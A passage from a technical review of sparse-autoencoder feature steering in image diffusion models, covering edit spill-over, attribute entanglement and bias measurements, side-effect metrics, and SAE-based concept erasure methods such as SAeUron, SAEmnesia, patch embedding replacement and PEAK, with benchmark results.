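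### How an edit reaches other places

In D-Scope, the added vector enters only the tokens inside the mask, yet the rest of the picture changes too. Attention is the likeliest carrier. In every later block, token $q$ takes in a weighted sum of what the other tokens contain. Leaving out normalisation, this is

$$\mathbf{o}_q = \sum_p a_{qp}\,V\mathbf{h}_p,$$

where $a_{qp}$ is the share of its attention that token $q$ gives to token $p$, and $V$ is a learned matrix. If the edit adds $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to every token in the mask $M$ and the shares stay the same, $\mathbf{o}_q$ changes by

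$$\Big(\sum_{p\in M} a_{qp}\Big)\,V\boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

Suppose a curtain token gives 10% of its attention to the dress, and $V\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has length 15. The unedited curtain token then receives a vector of length 1.5. In practice, the edit also alters the attention shares, and the curtain tokens pass on their own change in the next block. In FLUX.1, the edit can also spread through the text tokens, which exchange information with all image tokens. If the generator uses multiple steps, changes can build up between them.

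Some of this spreading is useful because attention helps the generator keep a picture consistent. If an edit turns a dress red, the dress's reflection in a mirror should turn red too. LPIPS still counts the change in the reflection as damage.

Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation by blocking attention. Some of the change they measured outside the object may instead come from tokens that received the vector directly, because each token in SANA-Sprint covers 32×32 pixels and their score leaves out a margin of only 12 pixels around the object.

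### A relevant feature is not necessarily a local one

The table gives the change outside the object in the D-Scope benchmark, as LPIPS in thousandths. For single features, it shows the average across the 15 dictionaries, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 393 | 290 | 421 |
| Dense oracle | 147 | 60 | 219 |
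| One feature, direct retrieval | 161 (147–169) | 58 (53–64) | 222 (213–231) |
| One feature, contrastive retrieval | 160 (153–176) | 52 (47–56) | 239 (230–255) |

Single features change the surroundings much less than a new prompt does, but they have no such advantage over dense directions. On the two SANA generators, the average feature changed the surroundings slightly more than the dense direction did and produced a smaller target gain. On Nitro, the average feature changed the surroundings less, but its target gain was also much smaller.

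Contrastive retrieval always raised the target gain, but it reduced the outside change for 8 of 15 dictionaries on SANA-Sprint, 14 of 15 on Nitro and none on SANA. In one SANA-Sprint dictionary, trained with the L1 rule on standardised tokens, it raised the gain from 19.7 to 30.8 and the outside change from 161 to 176. In another, a TopK dictionary with rescaled inputs, it raised the gain from 23.8 to 31.8 and reduced the outside change from 161 to 154.

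On SANA-Sprint, the JumpReLU dictionary with the least spill-over had the same outside change as the dense oracle, 147, but its gain was only 15.2, compared with the oracle's 38.8.

A feature can be relevant to the target and still change the rest of the image, so relevance and locality need separate tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is again because what activates a feature can differ from what its decoder direction does. Their figures can't fully isolate locality because they chose each feature's strength to maximize target gain. A feature that keeps gaining at high strengths therefore gets a stronger edit, which also changes the rest of the image more. Someone choosing between relevant features should compare how much each one changes the image outside the target at the same target gain.

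### Why other attributes change too

A decoder direction can add more than the pattern that activates the feature. Suppose a feature activates on red dresses, and most red dresses in the training images are satin. The SAE reconstructs those activations best if the feature's direction contains some satin as well as red. If the direction is $(1,\ 0.5)$, with red on the first axis and satin on the second, adding it at a strength of 2 to an image of a cotton dress also adds one unit of satin. People may not notice this from the images that activate the feature most, because most of those dresses are already satin.

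Even a direction without such a mixture can disturb other features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, describes this for language models with a first-order approximation. If $\phi_j(\mathbf{h})$ is the activation of a later feature $j$ as a function of the residual stream, adding $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$ changes it by about

$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi_j(\mathbf{h})^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i.$$

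The change is zero only if the added direction is perpendicular to the one that feature $j$ responds to, which cannot be true for every pair in a large dictionary. In the earlier pentagon example, an edit of strength 10 would raise each neighbouring feature by 3.1. The same reasoning should apply to a DiT, since it requires only that later features respond smoothly to small changes.

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of two U-Net generators to balance the gender, age and race of generated people. They found one feature for faces in side view that affected both age and gender, probably because such pictures often show older men. Gender was also split over several features, including one for short hair and one for moustaches. Suppressing the side-view feature to make faces younger could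 therefore also change their gender, and editing only the moustache feature would leave other signs of gender in place.

A comparison of SAE features with neurons suggests that editing SAE features can reduce unintended changes to the rest of the image. The goal was to even out the numbers of men and women produced by a face generator. The units to edit were chosen either by their activation or by attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributes to a classifier's gender score. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between images before and after the edit.

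| Edited units | Chosen by | Distance from an even split | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.226 | – |
| Neurons | activation | 0.190 | 0.806 |
| SAE features | activation | 0.303 | 0.939 |
| Neurons | attribution | 0.072 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | attribution | 0.002 | 0.948 |

SAE features preserved the picture better than neurons under both selection rules, but the SAE features chosen by activation made the imbalance worse. A competing method that uses a dense direction matched the best SAE version on gender, with a distance of 0.003 and a similarity of 0.947, but the SAE had a clear advantage on age. Overall similarity is a weak test of entanglement because it can't show whether an edit to gender also aged the faces.

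### Age, gender and skin tone

The most direct measurements of how attributes of depicted people shift together come from prompts rather than SAE features. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, applied an existing method for diversifying images to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net generator. When they corrected eight attributes one at a time for 26 occupations, other attributes became more skewed in over 29% of cases.

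To predict such conflicts, they generate 48 images for each variant of a prompt, such as "male" and "female", and have a vision-language model record the other attributes. They then compute

$$IS_{xy} = w_y^{\text{before}} - w_y^{\text{after}},$$

where $w_y$ measures how far attribute $y$ is from an even distribution, from 0 to 1, before and after balancing attribute $x$. If balancing ethnicity moved the gender skew from 0.3 to 0.7, the score would be −0.40. That was the score they found for athletes, because the generated South Asian athletes were mostly men. Links between attributes also appear in DiTs. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, librarians in informal clothes looked happier, and in FLUX.1 Dev, balancing the gender of musicians skewed their age.

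The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the actual results when Shukla and colleagues applied the diversifying method. The predictions depend on the vision-language model's accuracy, since randomly changing 5% of its answers shifted the scores by 10%.

Words that don't mention age or gender can also change several attributes at once. In *EmergencyBias* (2026), emergency scenes increased the skew in gender, age and skin tone, most of all in gender. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that emotion words shift combinations of attributes in ways that don't show up when each attribute is measured alone. Suppose a neutral prompt produces equal numbers of young women, young men, old women and old men, while a "happy" prompt produces only young women and old men, in equal numbers. Half the people are still women and half are still young, so counting gender and age separately would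 not show the change.

The associations extend to objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) added words for age, gender and ethnicity to prompts for eight kinds of object, such as cars, cups and sofas, and measured how much the objects' appearance changed compared with the plain prompt. In FLUX.2 Pro, "elderly" changed it the most (a score of 0.330) and "White" the least (0.186). So an edit that makes a person older might also change the furniture.

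These experiments show associations that the generators have learned, and the generators' features may have the same associations. But the experiments compare whole sets of images and don't measure how often adding a single feature in a DiT accidentally changes a person's age or skin tone.

### A score for side effects on faces

*CASL* (January 2026) tries to reduce entanglement by learning the edit for each concept separately from the SAE. It first trains an SAE on the middle layer of a U-Net face generator and freezes it. For each concept, such as smiling, it then learns a linear map $W_\Delta$ from the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$ to a change in the activation. Training uses 1,000 real images and a pair of descriptions, "face" and "smiling face". One part of the loss rewards a change in the picture that matches the change in the text, as measured by CLIP, and another penalises differences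 from the original picture.

The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ count as aligned with the concept. An edit uses the strongest $k$ of them:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} = W_\Delta(\boldsymbol{\alpha}\odot\mathbf{z})$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ holds the strength for the chosen features and zero for all others. The edit therefore uses a column of $W_\Delta$ instead of the SAE's decoder direction, so good results don't show that the decoder direction is clean.

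To measure precision, *CASL* introduces the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). Classifiers score each face on the 40 attributes labelled in the CelebA collection of celebrity photographs, before and after the edit, and

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average absolute change in the target attribute}}{\text{average absolute change in the other attributes}}.$$

The scores are logits, the classifier's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. If "smiling" changes by 3.0 and the other 39 attributes change by 0.6 on average, the EPR is 5.

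This average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the edit changes "smiling" by 3.0 and "male" by 3.9 but leaves the other 38 attributes unchanged. The average side effect is only 0.1 and the EPR is 30, although the edit may have changed the person's gender. The ratio also penalises correct edits, because a real smile affects other CelebA attributes, such as "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". And since the ratio uses absolute changes, an edit that moves the target in the wrong direction can still score well.

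In the main test, with 32 images per concept and one feature per edit, the method had the highest EPR on all five concepts:

| Concept | No edit | Best of five other methods | *CASL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.36 | 4.47 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 2.06 | 2.16 |
| Blond hair | 0.11 | 1.30 | 1.39 |

Only the lead on smiling is large, and among the classifiers tested it holds only with ResNet18, the one used for these scores. With each of the other three, SwiftEdit, a one-step editor that follows text instructions, scored higher on smiling. With one of those three, reconstructing the picture without editing it scored 0.907 for "big nose", higher than any edit. *CASL* advises using EPR only to compare methods under the same classifier.

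The choice of $k$ involves a trade-off. As the strength rose, the EPR for smiling stayed nearly constant when one feature was edited, so wanted and unwanted changes grew in proportion. The EPR fell when several were edited. But the single best feature detected smiling with only 67% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while sixteen features together reached 99%. The concept is evidently spread over many features, and editing more of them also changes more of whatever else they represent.

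### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring the side effects of every feature requires many runs of the generator. Duan tested whether statistics that are quick to compute could identify the cleaner features in advance, using 300 features from each of four language models. One statistic was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles others in the dictionary. Duan measured each feature's stability, meaning whether it shifts the output in the same direction across texts, and its collateral change, meaning the number of later features it disturbs per unit of effect on the output.

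The predictions were more useful in some models than in others. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and disturbed fewer later features (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less collateral change (0.21 against 0.28), with no clear difference in stability. The only clear benefit in Pythia 70M was in stability, and the only one in Gemma 2 2B was a small reduction in collateral change. The best predictor also differed between models, so a rule for screening features in a DiT would need measurements from that DiT. A first test could check whether features with crowded decoder directions cause more change outside the mask.

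### Controls for a new feature

Three comparisons help to separate a feature's side effects from other causes:

1. **The same seed without steering.** Run the same prompt, noise and settings through the whole editing process at zero strength. The result should match the original. If it doesn't, the process itself causes some of the change. In the *CASL* tests on real photographs, reconstruction without an edit already gave an LPIPS of 0.169, compared with 0.243 after the smiling edit.
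2. **A random direction of equal size.** Add several random vectors with the same length, mask and steps. If they change the surroundings as much as the feature does, the spill-over probably comes from the size of the disturbance. A feature for an unrelated concept is a useful second control, because the generator may respond more strongly to learned directions than to random ones.
3. **Unrelated prompts.** Apply the feature to pictures where its concept has no obvious place, and look for objects, colours or styles that keep appearing. For edits to people, use many prompts and noise samples, and count combinations of age, gender and skin tone as well as each attribute separately.

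## Removing an object or a style

Removing something from a picture is harder than adding it, because the generator has to draw something else in its place. If an edit removes a horse from a meadow, grass and sky have to fill the gap, and a "horse" feature contains no information about either. The word "horse" is usually still in the prompt, so later blocks and steps can draw the horse again. Deleting objects was the only type of edit in RIEBench where SAE features had no advantage over the alternatives.

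This makes the strength hard to set. If suppression is too weak, all or part of the horse stays in the picture. Strong suppression produces off-distribution activations, and the picture breaks down into grey patches, ghostly outlines or smeared texture. For some objects, there may be no strength that removes the object and keeps the picture intact.

Most work on removing objects or styles is called concept erasure or unlearning. It aims to stop a generator from producing, for instance, nudity or a living artist's style, whatever the prompt. The edit therefore has to find the concept without a mask from the user and leave pictures of everything else unchanged.

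### Pushing a feature below zero

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net generator. They switched off its cross-attention blocks one at a time to find the block that matters most for objects and the one that matters most for styles. For each of the two, they trained an SAE with 20,480 features on activations from all 50 denoising steps. Removing a concept then takes four steps:

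1. **Score the features.** For every denoising step, compare pictures with and without the concept, using the score that Surkov and colleagues adapted to find features for their edits. Select the features above a very high percentile.
2. **Check the activation.** At each position in the picture, edit a selected feature only if its activation exceeds its average over a validation set. Pictures without the concept should then stay almost untouched.
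3. **Multiply by a negative number.** Replace the activation $z_i$ with $\gamma\,\mu_i\,z_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation in pictures with the concept and $\gamma$ is a negative multiplier.
4. **Decode.** Turn the edited code back into an activation, add what the SAE missed, and let the remaining blocks run.

Suppose a horse feature has an activation of 2.0, its average in horse pictures is 1.5, and the multiplier is −10. The new activation is $-10 \times 1.5 \times 2.0 = -30$. Setting the feature to zero would subtract 2 units of its decoder direction, but this edit subtracts 32. The SAE's encoder never produces a value like −30, because it keeps only the 32 largest of 20,480 values, and these are positive in practice. The decoder was therefore never trained to reconstruct activations from such a code.

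Pushing the selected features below zero probably helps because they don't contain all of the generator's information about horses. Other features, other blocks and whatever the SAE missed can also contribute, and a large negative value may cancel some of their effect. But the rule also makes the size of the push depend on the feature's average value. With the same activation and multiplier, a feature that averages 0.5 would end at −10, and one that averages 3 would end at −60.

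### Three accuracies

Most of these methods report results on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 artistic styles. It combines them in prompts such as "An image of Horses in Van Gogh style" and supplies a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 finetuned to draw them all. Classifiers then name the object and the style in each picture. If the aim is to remove horses, the three scores are:

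- **Removal accuracy:** the share of pictures from horse prompts that the classifier no longer labels as horses.
- **Retention within the domain:** the share of pictures of other objects that it still labels correctly.
- **Retention across domains:** the share of pictures whose style it still labels correctly.

The table compares SAeUron with the competing method that had the highest average. Both competitors change the generator's weights.

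| Task | Method | Removal | Retention within | Retention across | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Styles | ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Objects | SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| Objects | SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |

SAeUron removed styles much more easily than objects. One feature per denoising step and a multiplier of −1 were enough for all 50 styles. Objects needed 1.9 features on average, and Cywiński and Deja had to tune the multiplier for each one, from −1 for waterfalls to −30 for cats. This fits the idea that removing an object leaves a gap the model has to fill, while a picture without its style still has a layout and objects to draw.

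SAeUron also works best on concepts that its SAE was trained on. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, SAeUron removed those styles with 99.8% accuracy and the other half with 51.0%.

Removal accuracy can overstate or understate how well an edit works. If the edit was meant to remove a horse and leaves only a grey smear, it counts as a success because the smear isn't a horse. A clean removal can count as a failure because the classifier has to name an object even when the picture contains none. Cywiński and Deja saw this second error when they tested object removal with prompts that an attack method had optimised to bring the object back. Removal accuracy fell sharply, but the pictures they show still lack the object, and the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. The classifier's labels were largely arbitrary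 because no other object had replaced the one removed.

### One feature for each concept

An unsupervised dictionary may spread "horse" over many features, so the user has to search for the right set. *SAEMNESIA* (Cassano, Renzulli et al., 2025) uses labels to gather each concept into one feature. Nobody has to label the training pictures by hand, because the prompts used to generate them already name the object and the style.

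They start from an ordinary SAE, assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature, and continue training with an extra loss. If $v$ is the encoder's value for the assigned feature before TopK, the loss for a picture that contains the concept is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}.$$

This loss term is 0.69 for $v=0$ and 0.05 for $v=3$, so training pushes the assigned feature to activate strongly whenever its concept is present. Two other terms keep activations sparse and discourage object features from activating together with style features. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.017 to 0.040.

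SAEmnesia averaged 91.51% on object removal, 9.22 percentage points more than SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues used 82.29% for SAeUron in this comparison instead of the published 83.69%, because they found an inconsistency in how its public code computed the scores. For each object, they count 210 settings to test with SAeUron, combining 7 multipliers with 30 possible numbers of features. SAEmnesia uses one feature per concept, so only the 7 multipliers need testing, 96.67% fewer settings. Its best multipliers were also smaller in magnitude, averaging −6.6 compared with −21.25 for SAeUron.

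Removing several objects at once still damages the model's ability to generate other things. With nine objects removed, SAEmnesia's removal accuracy was 92.4%, but its average retention had fallen to 60.9%. SAeUron did worse on both measures, with 64% removal accuracy and 48.4% retention.

A broad concept may not fit into one feature. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in images from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing one SAEmnesia feature left 47, and suppressing two left 9. SAeUron left 18 but needed 205 features, by Cassano and colleagues' count. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets each concept use many features but trains the dictionary to keep the activation patterns of different concepts separate.

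### Using features only to find the object

The same group later examined what suppression does to the activations and came to doubt the whole approach. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four SAEs: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE (a supervised design from language models that they adapted to images), and an SAE for SDXL Turbo from Surkov and colleagues. All the generators are U-Nets.

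For each UnlearnCanvas object, they generated a picture with and without suppression and recorded the activations at the layer of the SAE. The table shows how much of the suppressed activations fell outside the original distributions when they used the median multiplier of each method:

| SAE | Individual values outside | Vector lengths outside |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% |
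| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 83.7% | 100% |

Most of the original vectors had lengths around 100, but some of the suppressed ones reached 1,000, which is consistent with the artefacts in the pictures. When the group tried to remove horses, large negative multipliers ruined the picture and smaller ones left traces of the horse.

Their alternative, patch embedding replacement (PER), uses the SAE only as a detector. It marks every position where at least one of the concept's features exceeds its average activation, then widens the marked area by one position on each side. Each marked vector gives way to a copy of an unmarked one from the same picture:

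$$\mathbf{h}'_p = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h}_q & \text{if } p \text{ is marked}\\ \mathbf{h}_p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ is an unmarked position chosen at random for each $p$. If the horse and its margin cover 90 of the 256 positions in a 16×16 grid, the replacements come from the other 166. The generator produced these vectors itself, so their values and lengths are normal, and nobody has to choose a strength. The method also fills the gap with pieces of the background.

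Omitting the extra margin lowered removal accuracy with SAeUron's features from 85% to 49%, probably because neighbouring positions also carry information about the object. In a test with SAEmnesia, copying from the nearest unmarked position instead of a random one lowered removal accuracy from 78% to 60%, perhaps for the same reason.

The next table gives the results for object removal. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, checked each picture for artefacts. It detected them in 2% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% of those from SDXL Turbo.

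| SAE | Edit | Removal | Retention within | Retention across | Average | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | suppression | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.1% | 82.3% | 57.0% |
| SAeUron | PER | 85.4% | 81.1% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | suppression | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 91.5% | 49.8% |
| SAEmnesia | PER | 91.4% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 93.5% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | suppression | 78.1% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 89.9% | 43.1% |
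| G-SAE | PER | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.9% | 95.33% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | suppression | 13.9% | 85.6% | – | 49.7% | 61.0% |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | PER | 14.4% | 86.1% | – | 50.2% | 8.0% |

G-SAE with PER has the highest average of all the methods, at 95.33%, ahead even of SalUn, which changes the weights. The three accuracies alone do not measure most of the benefit, because for SAeUron and SAEmnesia the average rises by only about two points, while the share of pictures with artefacts falls by more than two thirds.

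The artefact score is also biased. The instructions for Qwen2-VL list large single-colour blobs, nearly uniform pictures and faint silhouettes as faults, and all three are typical of suppression. The instructions also allow noisy or heavily stylised pictures, so a patchwork of misplaced background might pass.

Human raters also favoured PER over SAEmnesia. In a sample of 150 images, 18 raters found artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and 10.0% of PER's. In a second study, 26 people compared the two methods on 47 pairs of images. They preferred PER in 75% of the judgements and SAEmnesia in 4%, and in most of the rest they called both images bad.

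PER depends on good detection. With SAeUron's features, it cut the share of artefacts from 98% to 4% for birds, but only from 57% to 53% for dogs, and did not improve results for people. It also does not reliably resist attacks. With the same features, optimised prompts lowered removal accuracy from 84.6% to 28.3% under PER and from 83.7% to 34.2% under suppression, though the earlier problem with the classifier's guesses also affects these figures.

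### Good detectors, poor control knobs?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that sparse features are good for detecting concepts but not inherently suitable for steering. Their evidence is convincing for removing objects from a U-Net with strong suppression, but the conclusion is too strong as a general claim about steering.

On SDXL Turbo, suppression and PER both left the object recognisable in about 86% of cases, so even normal replacement vectors usually did not remove it. Cassano and colleagues edited the colour and texture block rather than the composition block. Features from the colour and texture block can control surfaces, as in Surkov and colleagues' edits, but they are poorly suited to removing objects. PER's low rate of artefacts is also less impressive if most of the pictures still contain the object.

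The size of the edit matters too. In the invented horse example, the edit subtracts 32 units from a vector with a typical length of about 100. With a multiplier of −30, it would subtract 92, nearly as much as the whole vector. A strength of 0.15 in D-Scope adds only 15% of the typical length. Still, additive edits aren't always safe. G-SAE and the SDXL Turbo SAE also shift the activation along a feature's direction, and nearly all of their edited vectors had abnormal lengths. In DiTs, SafeDIG's edits also damaged image quality at high strengths.

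Part of the damage could also come from the SAE's reconstruction. Cywiński and Deja add back the reconstruction error, which is about 18% of the variance for the object block. The formula that Cassano and colleagues give for SAeUron and SAEmnesia omits this step. If their experiments also omitted it, some artefacts would appear even with a mild multiplier.

Xu and colleagues did not measure artefacts, so the successes of additive steering in DiTs are not a complete rebuttal either. A direct test would add and subtract the same feature in the same DiT, with edits of equal length, and have people judge both sets of pictures. If only subtraction produces artefacts, the problem is removal rather than the feature.

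### Suppression in diffusion transformers

The evidence on removal in DiTs is more limited. Shabalin and colleagues found that subtracting features in FLUX.1 removed only small details. Xu and colleagues had more success with styles. They report that individual features from the dictionaries they trained on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt can suppress a drawing or painting style without changing the generator or the SAE.

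Their edit keeps the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct, which avoids one possible cause of the damage in the U-Net tests. Removing a style also leaves the objects in place, so we can't infer much from this success about whether the same features could remove a horse.

### Capping the change

Lei and Yao (2026) limit oversized edits in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0, a U-Net. Small adapters and corrections for the current step bring the blocks' activations into a common form. The shared dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for separate SAEs from SDXL Turbo, and used about a quarter as many parameters.

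To erase a concept, they find ten features per block with SAeUron's score and subtract

$$\lambda\,\sigma_b\sum_j z_j\,g_j\,w_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

from the block's output. Here $\sigma_b$ restores the block's normal scale, $g_j$ falls from 1 for the best feature to 0.1 for the tenth, and $w_j$ is a weight for the current step that averages 1 over the run. The overall strength $\lambda$ is 10 for most concepts. With $w_j=1$, the best feature would go from an activation of 2 to −18, which is again far below zero. But Lei and Yao cap the average relative change at 0.2 per step. If the numbers in an activation have an average size of 1.0 and the edit would change them by 0.5 on average, the cap reduces this to 0.2.

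When Lei and Yao suppressed a horse or a motorcycle without specifying a replacement, the generator could draw something else, such as a person, in its place. The replacement often had the shape or position of the original object, because the layout forms early in the run and then persists. When a green truck was removed, its colour spread into the background. Features can also belong to several concepts. One of the ten best features for horses in the middle block was also among the ten best for cats and for dogs, and it activated on the animal's body in all three. Suppressing it to remove horses could therefore damage how the generator draws other animals.

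Lei and Yao found styles harder to remove than objects, the opposite of SAeUron's result. With 50 features per block instead of 10, their edit weakened styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour but did not fully remove them. The edit worked much better on the prompts used to find the features, which suggests that the main difficulty is finding features that also cover new pictures. UnlearnCanvas may make this easier than usual, because its generator was finetuned on the styles being removed and SAeUron's training prompts name every one of them. Lei and Yao trained on ordinary captions and excluded features active in more than 90% of cases, a filter that can discard widespread signs of a style, such as its lighting.

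On 142 prompts, the number of pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts fell from 59 to 1. The remaining case was a visible foot. The count doesn't measure how natural the other pictures looked.

### Moving the suppression into the weights

All the edits so far use an SAE that runs alongside the generator, so anyone with an open model's weights can leave the SAE out and get the original behaviour back. To prevent this, *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the SAE only during a short finetuning run, after which the generator works without it.

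They compare prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". A feature's importance is its average activation multiplied by the share of denoising steps at which it ranks among the strongest. They select the features that are important for the first kind of prompt but not for the second. Then they train a copy of the generator on

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F} z_i^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|\bar F|}\sum_{i\in \bar F}\big(z_i - z_i^{\text{orig}}\big)^2,$$

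averaged over positions and pictures. $F$ contains the selected features and $\bar F$ all the others, while $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the activation in the original generator. The first term pushes the concept's features towards zero, and the second keeps the rest as they were. Unlike SAeUron's rule, the loss has no reason to push a feature below zero. The run takes 100 steps and changes only the cross-attention weights.

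The second term is essential for preserving the generator's response to ordinary prompts. Without it, the detector's count of exposed body parts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 582 to 0, but FID on ordinary prompts was 184.9 and the pictures hardly matched their descriptions any more. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the count was 6, FID was 41.6, and the CLIP score for ordinary prompts was 26.5, close to the original generator's 26.6.

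PEAK also removed the cartoon character Snoopy and Van Gogh's style. The classifier recognised Snoopy in 94.8% of pictures before the change and in none afterwards, while its accuracy on other characters and objects stayed at about 94 to 95%. Its recognition of Van Gogh's style fell from 95.0% to 13.7%, and its recognition of other styles did not fall.

Jiang and colleagues set six features to zero, each connected with one of three categories of exposed body parts. Detections in those categories fell from 530 to 7, and each category's features mainly affected that category. Removing a concept therefore does not always require large negative values. PEAK's dictionary has only 1,280 features, compared with SAeUron's 20,480, so zeroing may be enough because each concept is spread across fewer features. No experiment tested this explanation.

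The weight change also held up fairly well against attacks. An attacker with full access to the model optimised prompts that recovered nudity in 16.1% of cases, compared with 98.3% for the original generator. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audits whether erased concepts are still represented inside a generator.

Jiang and colleagues also applied PEAK to FLUX.1 Dev. They first switched off its blocks one at a time and found that block 35 had a strong effect on objects. In the pictures, the target concept is gone and the rest of the scene is largely intact. These are selected examples without scores, so they show that the method can work in a DiT but not how often it does.
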